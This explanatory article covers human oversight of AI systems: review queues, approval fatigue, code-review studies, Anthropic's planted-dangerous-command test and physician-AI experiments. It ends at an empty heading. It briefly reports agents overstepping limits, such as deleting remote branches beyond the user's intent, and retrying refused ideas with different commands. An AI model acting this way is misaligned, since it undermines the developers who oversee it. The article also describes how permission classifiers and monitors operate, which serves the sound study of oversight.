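# Human reviewers of AI systems: delay, judgement and responsibility

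## What does a human reviewer of an AI system do?

A human reviewer of an AI system is a person assigned to check what the system produces or does, with power to approve it, change it or stop it. Examples include a radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a scan and a programmer who looks over code that a language model wrote. Engineers were already worrying about this job in the early 1980s, when the systems being checked ran chemical plants and flew aircraft. The job has grown since, partly because many AI systems now work as agents. An older system would return a single answer, but an agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files or sending messages, and somebody might have to check each one.

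Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when its behaviour creates a risk. They add that an organisation has to assign someone this job, and that the person needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to intervene.

### Where a person can step in

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a case in which a developer asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

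The earliest chance for a person to catch this is before the agent changes anything. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes a "plan mode", in which the agent reads files and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the code until the developer approves it. A developer who saw remote branches in the plan could take them out of it. In "Manual mode", the software instead stops before most commands and waits for the developer to approve or reject them, so the developer sees the deletion command itself.

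A person can also review the agent's work afterwards. A third setting lets the agent edit files in the project folder without asking, and the developer reads through the changes later. This suits code edits, which are easy to reverse. The agent must still ask before running a command like the deletion, for which later review would work badly.

When there is too much to read, people check a sample. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while an AI learning assistant helped 159 statistics students. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and commented on the assistant's answers. Their comments could not correct answers that students had already received. The lecturer used the comments to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

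Sometimes no person checks the individual action. In Claude Code's "auto mode", which is now usually on by default, a second AI model examines the agent's commands and blocks the ones it classes as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the developer for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

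All of these settings concern what the agent does while it works. The developer also has to check the finished code, which is a separate task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied the two checks separately, so little is known about whether people who read an agent's code carefully are equally careful about the commands they let it run.

Some reviewers can only approve or decline a request. People who claim Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million of these in 2024/25. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the system, a machine-learning model scores requests for fraud risk before DWP pays any money. An employee then looks at the available information for those marked as high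 risk and makes the decision.

### In, on and over the loop

In the usual vocabulary, the system is a loop that takes in a case, produces an output and moves on to the next. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot proceed until that person acts, as in Manual mode. A person is *on the loop* when the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can intervene. For example, a developer might follow the agent's commands as they scroll past, ready to stop it.

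A person *over the loop* sets the system's goals and limits and judges its results in aggregate. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, looked at statistical disparities between groups of claimants. The department was acting over the loop when it published the assessment and decided to keep the model running and retrain it. That decision did not settle any individual claim.

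Not everyone uses these terms this way. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's data protection regulator, uses both "over the loop" and "on the loop" for a supervisor who can take control when something unexpected happens. The European Union's expert group on AI, whose wording appears in *Human Agency and Oversight*, extends "on the loop" to include intervention while a system is being designed. The group's third term is "human-in-command", which datacraft's *Human oversight* explains as the ability to decide when and how to use the system at all, and which comes closest to "over the loop".

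Setting a system's terms is different from watching it run. Grab, a ride-hailing company that PDPC uses as a case study, has to make more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Nobody can approve each one, and it is hard to see how anyone could usefully watch them as they happen. People at Grab do review how well the model performs.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think that the difference that matters is causal and that the picture of a loop hides it. They ask what would happen without the person. If no output could take effect, the person is in the loop and their part is "constitutive", like a gate. If the system would produce its output anyway, but the person could prevent or change it, they are on the loop and their part is "corrective", more like a switch.

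An older scale of automation puts approval and veto at neighbouring levels. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. The two could look nearly identical on a screen. But if the system proposes deleting some branches while the reviewer is at lunch, an hour later the branches will still be there at level 5 and will have been deleted at level 6.

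A corrective reviewer who watches in real time can still change the current output, while one who reads last week's logs, like the statistics tutors, can change only what the system does next. Baum and Laux also count people who set limits in advance and revise them as results come in, a role that overlaps with being over the loop. On this account, correction is in real time whenever the person can act before anything takes effect, even if an office holds a day's decisions overnight so that someone can look through them before release.

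Whether a reviewer is a gate can depend on which requests are counted as part of the process. DWP writes that "there is always a human intervention and decision", which is right for the requests that the model flags. But the same record also mentions advance requests "that are approved automatically", so the reviewer is a gate only for requests flagged for a closer look.

Baum and Laux claim that human oversight is always corrective. They respond to an apparent counterexample, a developer who reads an agent's every command and refuses the bad ones, by saying that this developer has two roles. The developer is a part that the process needs in order to run, and also a monitor who judges it from outside. These roles can conflict, because a developer who has to click "yes" to get on with their own work has an interest in clicking "yes".

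Where one person must do both, Baum and Laux recommend an independent check at another level. Gaube and colleagues describe such layers in a hospital, where a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a system designer looks for declining accuracy over many reports, and a compliance officer can order retraining. Baum and Laux offer their vocabulary as a proposal, not as a survey of how people talk. Whether or not one adopts it, a compulsory click guarantees that a person acted, but not that they looked at the system's output.

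### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose a DWP employee only skims a file and so turns down an honest claimant. The employee is *responsible*, meaning that it is fitting to blame them, at least if they had the time and information to do better.

*Accountability* is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, and here it is not limited to the employee. DWP names the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the model's senior owner, and claimants can appeal against payment decisions. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the Independent Monitoring Authority, a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, also looked into concerns about discrimination against certain nationalities and sought assurances from the department. It took no further action, and DWP's own assessment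 found "minimal concerns" of discrimination.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. If a court ordered the department to compensate the claimant, the department would be liable, whether or not any employee deserved blame. If the employee had instead read everything carefully and an error in the records had misled them, perhaps nobody in the office would be to blame, but the department might still have to explain itself and pay.

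### What wears a reviewer down

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. An official who sees "high risk" on the screen may read an ordinary file as suspicious. People also show this bias when they don't look for problems because the machine raised no alarm.

DWP does not show employees the risk score or tell them that a model picked the case. It also includes some cases only as a control group, "to mitigate against human bias". DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random sample, a figure it calculates from the employees' decisions. If employees could see the scores, the scores could influence those decisions and bias the figure.

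*Approval fatigue* is a decline in attention caused by repeated requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, notes that the term was already in use in computer security. Some users turn the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session, and such automatic approval played a part in 80 of the reports. Even an attentive reviewer may have little information to judge a request by. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

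It is hard to tell from the outside whether a reviewer is tired. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they see, and suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but Anthropic also accepts that most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Developers can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

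Ideally, one would count *substantive review*, in which the person examines the case and could reach a different result. But the logs mostly contain *silent approval*, which has no written comment and may or may not follow a real examination. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust when it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. That looks more like a shift from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop") than like giving up on supervision.

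An *override*, a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the system proposed, leaves a clearer record, but it may not rule out as much as the reviewer thinks. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes how agents commonly look for another way to proceed after a refusal. If a developer refuses one command because they object to the whole idea, the agent may try the same idea with a different command.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then mostly watches, and takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the work demands more skill than usual. By then, the operator's skills have faded from lack of practice. Watching is also hard, and Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay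 attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training.

### Two views of the same person

One view is that the reviewer mainly causes delay. The reviewer is the *bottleneck*, the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole process. A developer cannot keep reading commands all night while an agent issues them. At DWP, flagged requests that an employee approves take a median of one day longer to pay than requests that go through automatically. The other view is that the reviewer supplies judgement that the system lacks and is responsible for the result. The developer knows which branches they meant, and has to answer to the colleagues who lost work.

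A commentary on Singapore Law Watch cites official guidance that calls for human approval at important checkpoints and for people to remain accountable, but warns that anyone who receives hundreds of requests a day will eventually approve them without thinking. The author would let an assistant spend $20 on stationery without asking, but would want to be asked about $20,000.

A human reviewer can both delay an AI system and add judgement, because they need time to read what they are judging. A developer who must approve an AI system's commands holds up the harmless ones along with a harmful deletion, and often cannot tell which is which before reading them. Without time to read, the developer cannot add judgement, and it becomes harder to say what they are responsible for. If they read everything, they may have too little attention left for the next command after two hundred harmless ones.

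## How much does human review slow an AI system down?

The delay from human review is the time a case waits while the reviewer deals with others, plus the time the reviewer takes to examine it. The examining time stays about the same however many cases there are, but the waiting time can grow without limit.

### When a delay becomes a bottleneck

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, who takes cases in the order they arrive. Cases arrive at random moments, and some need more time than others. The mean time from a case's arrival to the decision on it is then

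mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where "capacity" is the number of cases the reviewer can check in a day and "arrivals" is the number that come in, both on average.

If a reviewer can handle ten cases a day and eight arrive, the mean time per case is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day, of which the review itself takes a tenth of a day. If 9.5 arrive, the mean time is two days. Cases take four times as long because the workload has grown by less than a fifth, even though the reviewer works at the same speed.

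It may seem odd that anything waits when the reviewer could handle more cases than arrive. The reason is that cases come in bunches, and a quiet Monday can't be saved up for a busy Thursday. The busier the reviewer is, the fewer gaps there are in which to catch up. (If every case needed exactly the same time, the waits would be half as long, but they would rise in the same way.)

With 16 arrivals a day and a reviewer who finishes ten, the backlog grows by six cases a day, so the formula no longer applies. After 20 working days, 120 cases are waiting, and a new one has 12 days of work ahead of it. At 9.5 arrivals a day, review only delayed cases, but now the reviewer is a bottleneck who limits the process to ten cases a day, however fast the AI system produces them.

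If AI doubles the output of a team whose reviewer was coping comfortably, the reviewer's load can go from eight cases a day to 16. To get back to an average of half a day, the reviewer would need a capacity of 18 cases a day, which means spending about 27 minutes on each case instead of 48. The team could also find more reviewers, send half of the cases somewhere else, or produce less. On a blog about programming with AI, Willison (2026) quotes advice that developers limit how much code they let an agent write each day to what they can review.

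Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, deals with a single job that passes through several steps. If review takes a share r of the original time, and AI makes everything else s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

times faster. Take a job of ten hours, two of which go to review, so that r is 20%. If AI makes the rest ten times faster, those eight hours shrink to 0.8. The review still takes two, so the job now takes 2.8 hours and is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the two hours of review would remain, so the job can never become more than five times faster.

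If human review takes a fifth of the time a job requires and AI makes the other steps ten times faster, the whole job gets 3.6 times faster. Review then takes over 70% of the remaining time, so further speeding up the other steps helps less and less. Making them 100 times faster instead of ten raises the overall gain only to 4.8 times. Halving the review time, with no improvement in the AI, raises it to 5.6 times.

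### Human speed as the main limit

This arithmetic supports the view that human speed is now the main limit on how useful AI can be. Alexander Embiricos, who leads product development for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, argued for this view in December 2025 in an interview for Lenny's Podcast, *Why humans are AI's biggest bottleneck (and what's coming in 2026)*. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI Codex head says human typing speed is a bottleneck for AGI* (2025), he called the speed at which people type, or multitask while writing prompts, the "current underappreciated limiting factor".

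TechBriefly interprets this as a claim about reaching AGI, meaning AI that reasons at least as well as people do. The podcast's summary uses the phrase "AGI-level productivity", which is easier to defend because typing speed may well explain how much work people get out of a model, even though it explains little about what the model can do.

Embiricos made the same point about checking, saying that unless the agent also validates its own work, people are "still bottlenecked on, like, can you go review all that code?" The proposed solution is to have agents do the validating. Embiricos works for a company that sells such an agent, so evidence from other sources is useful.

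### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company that paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product.

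*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. This should cancel out anything that affected everyone equally, such as a holiday or the target itself.

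Output per active developer rose from about 21 pull requests a month to 44, so the company met its target after ten months. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. They cannot tell how much of the remaining increase also came from AI, because that part occurred across all developers at once. AI use fairly clearly raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on how the comparison is made.

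The company also had more people writing code, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The table below gives the shares that He and colleagues report for different kinds of review. The last two columns convert these shares into rough counts, based on 100 pull requests before the increase and 310 after it. Automated review overlaps with the other rows because a pull request can have both kinds.

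| Kind of review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval by a person | 50% | about 50% | 50 | about 150 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | about 100 |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% | 19 | about 260 |

He and colleagues call a review "substantive" if it includes a comment that a person wrote. This definition excludes careful readings that end in approval without comment, and includes a "nice!" typed without reading. The fall from 39% to 21% therefore suggests that people examined less, but doesn't directly measure how much they examined.

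Because the total number of pull requests tripled, people still commented on more of them than before. But there were also more reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if people had a fairly fixed amount of attention for reviews that produce comments, and nearly all of the additional pull requests received no comments from a person. Pull requests that no person reviewed became about nine times as common.

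The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI. After adjusting for size, the researchers found that these took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. In the ten-hour job above, a 20% longer review would reduce the overall gain from 3.6 times to about 3.1 times. The AI-labelled pull requests also drew about 9% more comments from people, but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret this as reviewers engaging more with the changes, rather than authors having more to redo.

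That 20% is a correlation, and developers may give AI the changes that are harder to review for reasons other than size. But the figure may also be too low, because towards the end of the period the company began to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for many of them.

Across the whole company, the delay grew and then seemed to go away. He and colleagues tracked the minimum time taken by the slowest tenth of pull requests, counting from the author's first saved version. It peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026. But for pull requests that received a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours before the increase to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

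So the queue for careful human review never got back to its old speed. The overall figure improved because the company routed work around people, and fewer pull requests joined that queue. Among merged changes, the share with a human comment fell from a peak of 48% before the mandate to 21%. The official target was the number of merged pull requests, which doubled and didn't show the bottleneck.

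These review figures are weaker evidence about causes than the output figures, because the company moved everyone to automated review at about the same time, so there were no unaffected colleagues to compare with. He and his colleagues also regard the company as close to a best case for AI adoption, with its generous budgets and many new code repositories. A typical firm would probably see a smaller increase in code.

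### Did anything go wrong as a result?

If human reviewers had been catching serious mistakes, more might have got through once they reviewed less. He and colleagues checked this by looking at reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks.

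This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It does not show that the missing human reviews were worthless, because the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the company may have sent its safer changes through the automatic route. A flat share of a growing total also means more reverts, and reverts per developer did rise, though more slowly than pull requests overall.

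Some kinds of harm would not appear in these figures. People revert a fault only after someone notices it, and code that works today but no one understands may cause trouble only when someone has to change it. The researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the code was to maintain.

Open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub went in the opposite direction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 these projects were merging over half of their agent-written pull requests without any human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for pull requests written by people. This may be partly because no executive had told these projects to double their output.

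Even this trend depends on what counts as review. In 40% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company in July and August 2026. Developers said that AI review helped with speed and quality, but those who used it did not report less difficulty in keeping up with the volume of pull requests. Developers with the heaviest loads may be the most likely to try it, which would hide a real benefit. But 71% also said that their own reviewing had shifted towards higher-level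 concerns, such as design and whether the change does what it was meant to do. If AI tools deal with the small defects, the work left for people may be the hardest to speed up.

### When checking means running an experiment

Testing may slow work down more than having a person read the AI's output. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, Willison describes software features that used to take a team three weeks and now take perhaps three hours. He says the bottleneck has moved to testing, because first ideas for a product are always wrong and someone has to try them out.

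Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

A growing backlog of this kind resembles the queue with 16 arrivals a day, except that a scientist who read twice as fast would not clear it. AI produces more hypotheses, but the laboratory can run only as many experiments as before. Mihai Codreanu, one of the survey's leaders, gives the example of a predicted function for a protein. Someone has to make the protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system. A mathematical proof, by contrast, can be checked against formal rules. Embiricos's claim fits programming much better than biology.

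The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. It also did not measure whether the waiting hypotheses were any good. Codreanu told Gamble that many of them seem worth considering (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). If most were poor, though, a long list of them would do science little harm.

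Scientists also spend time checking AI output in the ordinary sense. Codreanu told Hall that among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. That is a noticeable loss, but most of the saved time remains unless checking takes much more than a quarter of it.

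It is harder to say how much of the output people check. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. The scientists asked for a clarification, a check or a revision after about one request in three, and more often when the task needed more expertise. They may have checked some of the remaining answers elsewhere, for instance by running the code, which would not appear in the messages.

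### Reviewing in parallel or afterwards

One reply to Embiricos is that an agent can start its next task while a person reviews the last one. Amdahl's law then underestimates total output, because two hours of review delay only the job being reviewed.

Letting the agent keep working while it waits for review works well if the reviewer keeps up on average. If 16 items arrive each day and the reviewer can handle only ten, the backlog still grows by six a day. And if the agent builds its next five changes on one that nobody has reviewed, a rejection may undo all six.

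Another response to the delay is to let the work take effect and review it afterwards, or not at all. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a software product with Codex under a rule that no person would write any of the code. Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

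As output rose, the team's bottleneck became "human QA capacity" (QA is quality assurance, or checking that a product works as it should). The team responded much as Embiricos had recommended. They gave Codex the means to run the application, read its logs and record videos of a bug before and after fixing it. They also moved almost all review to other agents. People may still review a pull request but do not have to, and few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team with low output.

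Whether faults can be corrected later without much effort or harm depends on what the software does and who uses it. This product was a beta version used mostly by OpenAI's own staff, who could presumably put up with the occasional fault. Even so, the engineers at one point spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up poor code. They later gave most of that work to agents. Lopopolo does not yet know how well a codebase made this way will stay coherent over several years.

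Organisations disagree about how much human review to require. According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, requires a person to review every pull request. A company that has agents do its AI research must also decide how much of their work people should review, and more is at stake in that decision.

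Reviewing changes after they take effect removes the delay but not the work. If 16 changes a day take effect and a person can check 10, the unchecked ones pile up as before, except that they are now live. A faulty change made after 20 days would stay live for 12 days before a reviewer working in order reached it. Checking only a sample, or the riskiest changes first, would shorten that wait for the cases that matter most.

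Twelve days is tolerable for a misplaced button but would be far too long for the deleted branches in Anthropic's example, since colleagues would have noticed the loss long before any reviewer did. DWP holds flagged requests for Universal Credit advances rather than paying every request immediately and looking for fraud later. This delay can be worthwhile because DWP would otherwise have to recover money that people had already spent. But claimants whose requests turn out to be fine wait longer for money they may need that week.

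## Do human reviewers improve the decisions they review?

Holding up a payment for review is worthwhile if review leads to better decisions. Testing this requires comparing the results with what would have happened in the same cases without a reviewer, which organisations rarely know. They usually have a log of what reviewers approved and overrode, but neither the approval rate nor the override rate shows whether review improved the decisions.

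Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, 30 of them harmful, and two developers who review them each have an override rate of 3%. One rejects exactly the 30 harmful commands. The other rejects 30 at random, which on average stops about one harmful command and lets 29 through.

### What a reviewer has to beat

Two other rates matter more. The catch rate, c, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If the system is wrong in a share e of all cases, review makes the results more accurate only when

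e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. In 100 cases, the reviewer removes 5 mistakes and adds 4.5, so review barely helps. If engineers then halve the system's error rate, the same reviewer removes 2.5 mistakes and adds 4.75, so review makes the results worse.

A reviewer's mistakes often aren't equally serious, so counting them equally can be misleading. Refusing a harmless command delays a developer by a minute or so, while approving a harmful deletion could destroy a week of a team's work. Where such deletions are possible, a reviewer who raises many false alarms may still be worth having.

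Whether a reviewer improves decisions also depends on what would replace the reviewer. Without one, the system might run unchecked, another program might check it, or a person might do the whole job without AI.

### One dangerous command per session

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic directly measured how often human reviewers catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous would have run either way. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

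Compared with no review, the testers stopped 143 dangerous commands, but the automated check allowed only 6 of these. Adding the testers to a system that already ran the check would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check also blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved. The testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. If their misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the check, rather than 6.

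Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%. The automated check did equally well throughout. This fits approval fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when fresh.

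None of the testers was working on their own project. A developer who approves a bad deletion at work may lose their own files, whereas a tester loses nothing, so 13.6% could be well below what developers manage at work. On the other hand, people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the program, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The study shows that this kind of prompt can fail badly as a safeguard, but not how often it fails in real work.

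Anthropic also has some evidence from people working on their own projects. Among user sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The results also depend on an AI model's judgement of how serious the harm was.

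### Are people better at judging plans?

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. A plausible explanation is that people are good at judging what an agent is trying to do but bad at judging isolated steps. A developer knows what they wanted and can easily compare it with a plan in ordinary language. To judge a single command, they have to work out what it would do and why the agent needs it.

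But people could also reject plans more often simply because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a developer has a 3% chance of objecting to a single command, has the same chance of objecting to each part of a plan, and rejects the plan if any part seems wrong. With 16 parts, the chance of rejection is 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%. That is 13 times the rate for a single command, although the developer is no better at judging plans. Real objections would not be independent, as this calculation assumes, and nobody knows how many parts a typical plan has.

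A developer might also turn down a plan only because they prefer another software library. Plans may be wrong more often than commands. Fatigue probably contributes too, because a developer sees a few plans and many commands.

The 39% figure fits the idea that people judge aims better than steps, but it is weak evidence for it. Anthropic planted dangerous commands but no faulty plans. A fair test would hide the same fault, such as the deletion of shared branches, in a plan for some reviewers and in a single command for others, then compare how often each group caught the fault and how often it raised false alarms. Even good judgement of a plan will not help if the agent later departs from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

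### Physicians and a failing AI

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but a physician who reviews an AI's diagnosis often has to judge a case where the right answer is unclear. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave its own answer for each. The researchers told the physicians that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier validation, but its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. In the last block, the picture of each heart sound also failed to match the audio, as a further sign of a malfunction.

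In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians who used it about 81%, because they overrode some of its right answers. As the AI became less accurate, the physicians did better than it did, so they were correcting some of its mistakes. By the last block, the AI was always wrong and the physicians were right about 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

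Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, so the experiment also measured their accuracy without it. This unaided accuracy stayed roughly the same throughout, but from the second block onwards the physicians' final answers were less accurate than their unaided ones. The reviewers therefore improved on the failing AI's decisions, but physicians working without the AI would have done better still.

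After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse.

Schlicker and colleagues expected that answering before seeing the AI's answer would protect people from its influence, since they would have their own view to defend. In the last block, those who answered first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap in that block could partly be chance, so the result is better evidence that answering first did not help than that it did harm.

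Loss of confidence in themselves may explain why people abandoned correct answers they had just given. Among those who answered first, confidence in their initial diagnosis fell across the blocks, even though its accuracy did not. It also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to blame themselves when they and the system disagreed. This explanation seems plausible, and blaming themselves even seems reasonable if they had only the advertised figure to go on. In a hospital, they could have examined the patient or asked a colleague. The AI might also have failed more gradually there, which would have been harder to notice.

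People can also make the opposite mistake and stick to their own view when the machine is right. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI on 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI identified all 100 severe cases. Five cardiologists reported on the same scans with and without its help. The help did not improve their rate of diagnosis, but it did improve referral for further investigation, so some of the patients they failed to diagnose might still have been diagnosed later.

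### When people and AI do better together

Both mistakes appear in many older experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The gain over people alone was 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that makes different tasks comparable, and the loss against the better of the two was 0.23. The loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as approving or rejecting something. In tasks such as writing, the combination seemed to do better than either alone,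 but there were too few results to be sure.

The average combines two very different results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate and the two together 90%.

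The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. In the terms used above, they have a high catch rate and a low false-alarm rate. The people judging hotel reviews had little basis for deciding when to disagree with the AI.

These experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and AI has since become much better at many tasks. If review by people who are worse than the AI at a task still lowers accuracy, it will now do so in more cases. But the experiments measured only performance on the task, not other things a reviewer might provide, such as knowledge of what the user wanted.

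*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that this picture is too gloomy because the experiments gave people so little chance to learn. The paper re-examines the 74 papers behind the earlier analysis. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the papers told any participants whether their answers were right. People and AI together did somewhat better in experiments with that feedback, though the difference was uncertain.

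Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations made no significant difference overall. Berger and colleagues found that explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31 compared with the better of the human or the AI alone. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, although the true gain could be zero. People who never learn the right answer can judge an explanation only by whether it sounds convincing. With feedback, they can learn which kinds of explanation to distrust.

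None of the original experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences could explain the pattern. A loss in accuracy also doesn't prove that explanations make people defer more, because people may instead have rejected right answers. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased unwarranted trust, and in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Explanations probably raise deference in some settings, but the evidence does not support a general rule.

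Many reviewers get explanations but little feedback on their decisions. A developer who approves a command usually hears about it again only if it causes a visible problem. If they reject one, they may never learn whether it would have been harmless.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

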